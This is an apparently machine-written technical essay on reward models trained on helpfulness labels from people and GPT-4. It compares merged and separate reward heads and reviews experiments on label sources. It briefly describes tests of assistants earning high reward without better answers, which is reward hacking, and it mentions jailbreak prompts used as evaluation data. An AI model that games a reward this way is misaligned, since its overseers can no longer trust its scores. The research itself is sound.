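Their method lets a user choose the balance between helpfulness and brevity. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, a response that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity gets a reward of 20, while a shorter one that scores 62 and 40 gets 25.6. A user who cares only about helpfulness would get the longer response. The weights don't let either user choose which raters' idea of helpfulness to apply.

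### How researchers still use ArmoRM's heads

Researchers were still using the separate heads of ArmoRM (2024) in 2026. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying how reward models work internally, can analyse each of the 19 heads separately. It doesn't reduce the gate to one fixed set of weights, because the weights change with every prompt.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used ArmoRM to score assistants on one quality at a time. Before the main training, they scored one response to each of 400 prompts. For models prepared with HelpSteer data, helpfulness scores correlated at 0.98 with correctness and about 0.10 with complexity. For models prepared with UltraFeedback data, helpfulness correlated at 0.81 with truthfulness and 0.85 with honesty.

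In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) used the five UltraFeedback heads to train a model to offer several answers, each suited to a different balance of qualities. This works only if the heads disagree about which answer is best. But the average correlation between heads was 0.95 on responses from this model and 0.82 on responses from a model trained with a single reward. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues concluded that the five heads were close to a single score, and their method had little or no advantage there.

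So a separate head doesn't guarantee a separate measurement. GPT-4 supplied the labels for all five UltraFeedback heads, and the labels may be so similar because of a halo effect, overlapping rubrics, or responses that really were good or bad in every respect. These correlations are between different qualities, so they don't show how far people and GPT-4 differ on helpfulness.

Separate heads make it easy to check whether two labels with the same name measure the same thing. A developer could score a few thousand new responses with both of ArmoRM's helpfulness heads and correlate the results. The scores would estimate how the two sources would have rated the same responses, which the original datasets can't show. The estimate would be rough, because both heads use the same features and each would have to score responses unlike those it learned from. If the correlation were low, it would be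 worth paying for people and an LLM judge to score some of the same responses.

### Why equal endpoints don't make two scales equivalent

Rescaling gives two labels the same minimum and maximum but doesn't make the scores in between mean the same thing. For instance, the correct one-word answer "No" would get a rescaled helpfulness score of 1 under HelpSteer2's guidelines but 0.5 under a literal reading of UltraFeedback's rubric. A merged head would treat these scores as different amounts of the same quality.

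Rescaling also depends on knowing the original range. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's scale as 1 to 10 when they explain the rescaling, but elsewhere they say each rating has five levels. If someone rescaled ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to the range 0 to 1 as though the scale ran to 10, a 5 would become 0.44 instead of 1. A separate head would still rank responses in the same order, because only its units would change. A merged head would learn to treat GPT-4's highest score as lower than a HelpSteer score of 2 out of 4, which becomes 0.5.

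Developers could instead subtract each source's average score and divide by its standard deviation. That would remove a constant difference in strictness, but also any real difference in quality between the two datasets' responses.

If people and GPT-4 have scored the same responses, a developer can properly convert between their scores. For example, if responses that people score at 0.8 typically get 0.6 from GPT-4, the developer can map one score to the other. But even a perfect conversion would leave the disagreement in the earlier example. GPT-4 scores B above A, so any conversion that preserves GPT-4's order will still put B above A.

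### Other ways to account for the source

Developers have options between full merging and separate heads. The table applies them to the earlier example, assuming each model has enough data to learn its target exactly.

| Design | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| One merged head | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Separate heads | 0.8 from people, 0.5 from GPT-4 | 0.5 from people, 0.6 from GPT-4 |
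| One head that is told the source | 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the source | 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the source |
| One head plus an offset for each source | 0.05 below B | 0.05 above A |
| One head that predicts a mean and a spread | 0.54, spread 0.10 | 0.59, spread 0.03 |

A developer can train a single head on labels from several sources and add each label's source to the input. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar method, in which the reward model receives a different system prompt (an opening instruction) for each domain. The prompt identifies the kind of question being scored, but not who rated the training examples. A prompt such as "score this as HelpSteer's annotators would" could identify the raters.

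With squared loss, a model that is given the source can learn m_s instead of the average across sources. It also shares what it learns across sources, which helps when one has few labels. However, if the text reveals which dataset an example came from, the model can do well in training while ignoring the instruction that names the source. It might then predict GPT-4's score for any response that resembles those in UltraFeedback, even when the developer asks for a human score. Training on responses scored by both sources would help prevent this, because the text alone wouldn't determine the score.

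Offsets are a simpler option:

predicted score = quality(prompt, response) + offset_s

The offset plays the same role as severity in the Rasch model. In the example, people average 0.65 across the two responses and GPT-4 averages 0.55, so people's offset is 0.1 higher. Removing this difference lowers people's scores for A and B equally, so B still leads by 0.05. Offsets therefore suit sources that measure the same construct with different strictness. They make no difference to a model trained on pairs, because they cancel. If the sources have no responses in common, the offsets may reflect differences in dataset quality rather than strictness.

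A model can also learn how much the scores vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets where annotators disagree, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to train reward models that predict a mean and a standard deviation. In the example, a developer could tell from the larger spread for A that its scores are disputed, but not that people rate A highly and GPT-4 doesn't.

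### When merging is the better choice

Each separate head trains on less data, which can matter more than a small difference between the sources. In ArmoRM, each head weighs 4,096 features from the language model Llama-3 8B. HelpSteer's 35,000 examples amount to about nine per feature, while the merged set would have 67.

For ordinary linear regression with d features and n examples, a standard approximation for the extra prediction error from having limited data is:

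extra error = σ² × d / (n − d − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the random error in the scores. The extra error is about 0.13σ² for a head trained only on HelpSteer and 0.015σ² for the merged head. But the merged head also aims at the wrong target if the developer wants people's scores. If D is the typical difference between people's and GPT-4's mean scores, the merged target is off by 0.87D. Merging predicts people's scores better when

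(0.87D)² < 0.13σ² − 0.015σ²

which means that D must be less than about 0.39σ. If the random error in a human score has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, the sources' mean scores can differ by at most about 0.08.

This is only a guide, because it assumes equally noisy labels, linear relationships and no protection against overfitting. Methods that shrink unreliable weights would reduce the advantage of merging. The benefit of extra data also falls as the human dataset grows, while the error from a wrong target remains.

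Merging can also dilute quirks specific to one source. For example, people may overlook errors in confident answers, and an LLM judge may become stricter when its provider updates the model. Suppose both sources measure the same construct, and each adds an independent quirk with a standard deviation of 0.1. A merged head with equal weights would reduce the standard deviation to 0.07. With the weights implied by ArmoRM's dataset sizes, it would fall only to 0.088, because GPT-4's quirks would dominate. If both sources share a quirk, such as favouring long answers, merging won't reduce it.

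A merged head also produces one score without requiring a gate or a choice of weights. This is convenient when the sources agree closely, because the weights would make little difference. When they disagree, a developer can train separate heads and choose how to weight them into one score. For an assistant meant to satisfy people, the developer could use the human helpfulness head for the reward and the GPT-4 helpfulness head only to flag responses for checking. A merged head doesn't allow that choice, because the dataset sizes and the wording of each response have already set the weights.

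## Training experiments with labels from different sources

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a label's source would be to train the same model on the same responses several times, changing only the raters or their instructions. Most experiments that come close also change the responses, the base model or the amount of data.

### Gains with several possible causes

Wang, Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone.

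| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |

Nearly all of the gain came from Chat Hard, where a reward model must distinguish a great response from a good one, and from Reasoning, which covers math and code.

ArmoRM added a gate and a length correction as well as separate heads. The gate's training pairs included 80,000 from research on checking mathematical reasoning step by step, which may have improved the Reasoning score. The paper doesn't report a version in which the two helpfulness labels share a head, so the gain isn't evidence that keeping them separate helped. Training that version would have taken little compute because the features were already saved.

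Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback's scores alone and another on UltraFeedback mixed with three other preference datasets. The mixture adds new prompts and responses as well as new labels, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels either.

In a later experiment, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one model with two kinds of head on a shared backbone. They trained a Bradley-Terry head on Skywork80K, a set of preference pairs, and a group of regression heads on HelpSteer2's human scores. They kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared in Skywork80K, so the HelpSteer2 data added labels but no new prompts or responses.

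The team then tested whether an assistant could get high rewards without giving better answers. One test used best-of-n sampling, in which each reward model selected its highest-scoring response from up to 405 per prompt. A larger reward model, standing in for human judgment, then scored the selected responses. The jointly trained model did best. Combining scores from separately trained Bradley-Terry and regression models did worse in this test than using the Bradley-Terry model alone, because the regression model was weaker.

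This favours a shared backbone over two separate models, at least when one label set is small. It doesn't show that HelpSteer2's human annotators contributed something an LLM judge couldn't have. Testing that would require training a second version on an LLM's scores for the same responses.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a response's average score from the regression heads has a lower limit that rises with its Bradley-Terry score:

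average regression score ≥ c × Bradley-Terry score − ε

One condition is that the two label sets agree overall, which makes c positive or zero, so the result doesn't cover sources that conflict. The result also doesn't determine which of two responses has the higher average on the regression heads, because it only sets a minimum for each. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 4 and 2 must average at least 1 and 0. Their actual averages could be 1.2 and 3, which would reverse their order.

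### Scores and choices from the same annotators

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same annotators supplied both the scores and the choices, so differences between the resulting reward models can't be due to different raters. Each format worked about equally well alone, and combining them worked better. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues further trained their helpfulness-score model on choices, its RewardBench score rose from 93.0 to 93.7. When they instead converted the scores into pairs for the second stage, the model reached only 92.9. The choices therefore seem to have contained information that the scores lacked.

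These gaps are small. Removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench's lowered the best of these scores from 93.7 to 93.3. The team also tested several saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best score, which favours the setup whose scores varied most between versions.

The effect on a trained assistant was larger. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of assistant responses, the assistant trained on real choices scored 40.4 and the one trained on converted scores 32.6. On Arena-Hard, they scored 52.8 and 47.7. But the two sets of pairs weren't identical, because annotators had given equal helpfulness scores in about 27% of the comparisons, and equal scores don't indicate which response is preferred.

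### The benchmark's own labels

Benchmarks also rely on labels. In RewardBench's Chat Hard category, people decided the better response in some subsets and GPT-4 did in others. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model, trained on human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included judgments by GPT-4.

| Chat Hard subset | Who chose the better response | Model trained on human labels | Skywork model |
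|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The models' scores differed by at most 2.2 points on the human-labelled subsets and by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the GPT-4-labelled ones. The Skywork model may have learned GPT-4's particular standard, but the two models also had different base models and training responses, and the subsets test different kinds of mistake. The same caution applies to ArmoRM, which gained 11.7 points on Chat Hard after training largely on GPT-4's ratings.

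*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) instead used reward models to check a dataset's labels. Many developers train on a version of UltraFeedback that reduces its four scores to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. The study used three scorers to rate 500 random pairs from this version and counted how often each gave the chosen response the higher score.

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback |
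|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM's final score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's safety head | 45.2% |

The study concludes that the labels are consistent with a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality. ArmoRM's 74.6% adds little support because both its heads and its gate were trained on UltraFeedback. The Skywork model was not trained on UltraFeedback, so its 73.0% is better evidence that the labels reflect something other general-purpose scorers also rate highly.

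The safety result is harder to interpret. Safety is irrelevant to most ordinary requests, and a safety head that chose at random on those would agree with the labels half the time. The head agreed with the labels on 226 of 500 pairs, compared with the 250 expected by chance. It would need to oppose the label on only 9.6% of the pairs, and choose at random on the rest, to produce this result. Allowing for sampling error, that share could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

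Even that small group may not involve safety. The head was trained on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and may reward features of that dataset's safe answers, such as refusals, even when a user only wants help with algebra. Comparing agreement on risky and harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations. UltraFeedback's rubrics don't cover safety, so low agreement with a safety score doesn't show that its helpfulness labels are invalid.

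### Human and GPT-4 labels in assistant training

Tsoi and Dönmez trained assistants on two qualities at once, helpfulness and one other, using labels from either HelpSteer or UltraFeedback. To predict whether one assistant could improve on both, they measured two things before training. One was the correlation between the qualities in a starting model's responses. The other was the conflict rate, which is how often the two labels favour different responses in the same pair.

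| Second quality | Correlation with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Settings in which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| HelpSteer coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| HelpSteer complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer brevity | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| UltraFeedback truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

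The settings differ in how much weight training gave to helpfulness. For HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the results fairly well. For UltraFeedback, the measurements suggested that the two qualities were compatible, but every trained assistant got worse on the second quality.

Much of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive text, so it may not mean that GPT-4's labels are a poorer guide than people's. Assistants trained on UltraFeedback wrote answers of up to about 970 words, and over 95% of their responses repeated some four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses with a block on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 for UltraFeedback and barely changed for HelpSteer.

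The two groups of assistants also started from different language models, Llama 2 7B and Alpaca 7B, and were trained on different responses. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each assistant only once and scored the results with ArmoRM, whose heads had been trained on these same two datasets. The experiment gives good reason to be careful when evaluating assistants with reward models, but it doesn't isolate the difference between human and GPT-4 labels.

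### Changing the human raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the raters while keeping the questions fixed. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Everyone saw the same definitions and used the same five-point scale. About 85% of the time, the raters of a response disagreed at least slightly.

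The team then used DPO to train seven language models on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings per group. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046.

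These effects of the rater group are small but fairly consistent. They don't show that the groups had different constructs in mind, because the groups also differed in strictness. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. Each person rated only five of the 1,761 responses, so two groups' training sets wouldn't have contained exactly the same responses. Participants also rated helpfulness, but the team trained only on the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings.

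The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Ali and colleagues compared five ways to handle disagreement about toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data is a serious confound, especially for the last row, because if raters were unanimous on about 15% of the responses, only about 260 were left for training. Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer, since both give at most one label per response, and averaging still did better. An average preserves some of the difference between a narrow split and a unanimous verdict, which a majority vote discards.

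*HelpSteer2-Preference*, in contrast, reports a gain from removing strong disagreements. With those examples removed, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best RewardBench score before a final adjustment was 93.7. Keeping them lowered the score to 92.7, and using every annotator's choice instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3. Filtering left less data, so data volume can't explain the gain. RewardBench designates one response in each pair as better, which may favour removing disputed examples, whereas toxicity depends more on who is reading. Neither experiment measured how well the trained model predicted the judgements of raters whose views the filtering removed.

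Ali and colleagues also reduced the five-point toxicity ratings to three points and then to two. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point ratings, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The raters had all used the five-point scale, so the comparison measures the effect of discarding detail after collection. The two-point version also dropped all neutral ratings.

### Pooling labels that conflict

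Some of the clearest evidence that merging datasets can do harm comes from labels with different names. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. When a developer merges datasets without recording each label's source, that source is hidden context.

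Regression averages scores across hidden contexts, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. In their version, a response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses in the comparison set. The proof assumes unlimited data, all pairs compared equally often, and a model flexible enough to learn any scores.

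Suppose a crowd supplies 60% of the choices among three answers to the tenant, A, B and C, and lawyers supply 40%. The crowd prefers B to A and A to C. The lawyers prefer A to C and C to B.

| Answer | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks A first. If the dataset contained only A and B, it would rank B first, even though nobody's opinion of either had changed. A merged ranking can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

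Borda count also gives little weight to strong preferences. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but a few users badly need that information. Regression on everyone's scores would favour mentioning the grant, while a model trained on choices would learn to leave it out.

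Merging labels doesn't always distort the ranking. If the hidden differences affect every response in the same random way, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average value, as regression does. Merging can distort the ranking when sources differ about particular kinds of response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-value ranking from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

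One experiment tested the effect of merging the two kinds of labels by training one reward model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness choices, another on its harmlessness choices and a third on both. It then measured how often each model preferred the harmful response in pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness choices | r² |
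|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The merged model was less accurate on helpfulness than the helpfulness model and much less safe than the harmlessness model. The instructions don't explain all of this, because the two halves also contain different conversations. But the main cause is fairly clearly that a detailed answer to a dangerous request can be both more helpful and more harmful.

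The r² column comes from reward models that predict a mean and a spread:

r² = variation in the means / (variation in the means + average squared spread)

A low r² means that the text alone leaves much of the variation in preferences unexplained. It fell to 0.53 for the merged labels, with the model never given the instruction behind each choice. Developers could try the same check on two helpfulness datasets by comparing r² for each with r² for the two combined. A sharp drop would be a warning that the labels may measure different things, though differences between the datasets' responses could also contribute.

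Predicting a spread of scores for each response also allows a more cautious reward. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, one version preferred the harmful response in 13.4% of cases instead of 32.1%, and its helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. This method suits conflicts in which one side is warning about danger. It would be a poor way to decide whether a crowd or GPT-4 has the better idea of helpfulness, because it penalises any response they disagree about.

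Ali and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained on two qualities together. Training on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, while training on both toxicity and emotional awareness ratings lowered it by 0.159. The combined training improved emotional awareness by 0.084, about the same as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings alone.

### Swapping LLM judges under one rubric

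Changing the rater can also make very little difference. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) collected 2,400 answers from four language models to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with a set of retrieved passages, and half of the sets lacked the passage needed to answer the question. Four LLM judges labelled every answer under the same instructions.

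A fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. If the passages were insufficient, the rule preferred declining to answer over answering. Otherwise it compared two answers on whether they attempted the question, then on faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness, in that order, and the first difference decided the winner. The main judge's labels produced 1,220 preferences. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt these from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The remaining 7.1% presumably became ties.

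Merging the preferences of two of these judges would give a reward model contradictory labels for roughly one pair in 80. That should hardly matter, which is good evidence that changing the judge doesn't have to change the training target.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable to agreement. The judges had expert reference answers for correctness and completeness, chose from a few defined categories and rated each quality in a separate call. Recognising whether an answer declines the question is also fairly easy. The 91.7% excludes the 2,380 comparisons that the main judge tied, although other judges may have seen a difference in them. All four judges were language models and may share mistakes, and Franzone and colleagues say that agreement between the judges doesn't replace checking by legal experts.

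In the same project, the responses affected accuracy more than so few reversals plausibly could. One reward model chose correctly on 59.3% of the test pairs before training and 61.9% after training on the original legal pairs. When the team rewrote responses so that good and bad ones had similar lengths, accuracy rose to 81.8%. Two datasets could therefore produce very different reward models even if their raters agreed completely.

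### The experiment that would isolate the source

None of these experiments tests merged and separate heads on two sets of helpfulness labels for the same responses. Such a test would also need to separate the rater from the rubric, by having a crowd and an LLM judge each score every response under both HelpSteer2's and UltraFeedback's definitions. That gives four sources:

| | HelpSteer2 rubric | UltraFeedback rubric |
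|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Source 1 | Source 2 |
| LLM judge | Source 3 | Source 4 |

No crowdworker should score the same response under both rubrics, because the first score could influence the second. The test would also need repeat scores to measure reliability, and some pairs of responses written so that neither is better on all three of accuracy, completeness and warmth.

Researchers would then train one merged head, four separate heads and a head that receives the source as an input, all from the same base model. They would test every head on new labels from each source. A single overall accuracy figure would hide how well each head predicts each source's labels, since a merged head could score well on average by matching whichever source supplied most of the test labels.

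The merged head would have four times as many labels as each separate head, so the comparison also needs a merged head trained on a quarter of the labels from each source. If the merged head beat the separate heads only when trained on all the labels, its advantage would come from the extra labels. Running each comparison with both a frozen and a trainable backbone would show whether the sources affect each other through shared features.

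The likely size of the effect depends on how closely the sources agree. If two sources have equal weight and spread, and their noise-free scores correlate at ρ, a perfectly trained merged head correlates with each source's noise-free scores at √((1 + ρ)/2). If the scores follow a bell curve, this correlation also determines the share of pairs that the merged head would put in the wrong order for each source.

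| Correlation between the sources | Merged head's correlation with each | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 24% |

The last row roughly matches the agreement Narayanan found between experts and crowdworkers on the coherence of summaries. At 0.95, merging reduces accuracy only a little, and the extra data could easily make up for it. The measured loss would also be smaller than the true loss because test labels contain errors. If 20% of them were wrong at random, a true loss of 5 percentage points would appear as 3. Detecting a 3-point loss reliably would take a few thousand test pairs and several training runs of each model, since details unrelated to the label source can change RewardBench scores by up to a point.

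The final step would be to train an assistant with each reward model and have users who took no part in the labelling compare the assistants' answers. A reward model can predict its own source's labels very well and still reward answers that users don't find helpful.
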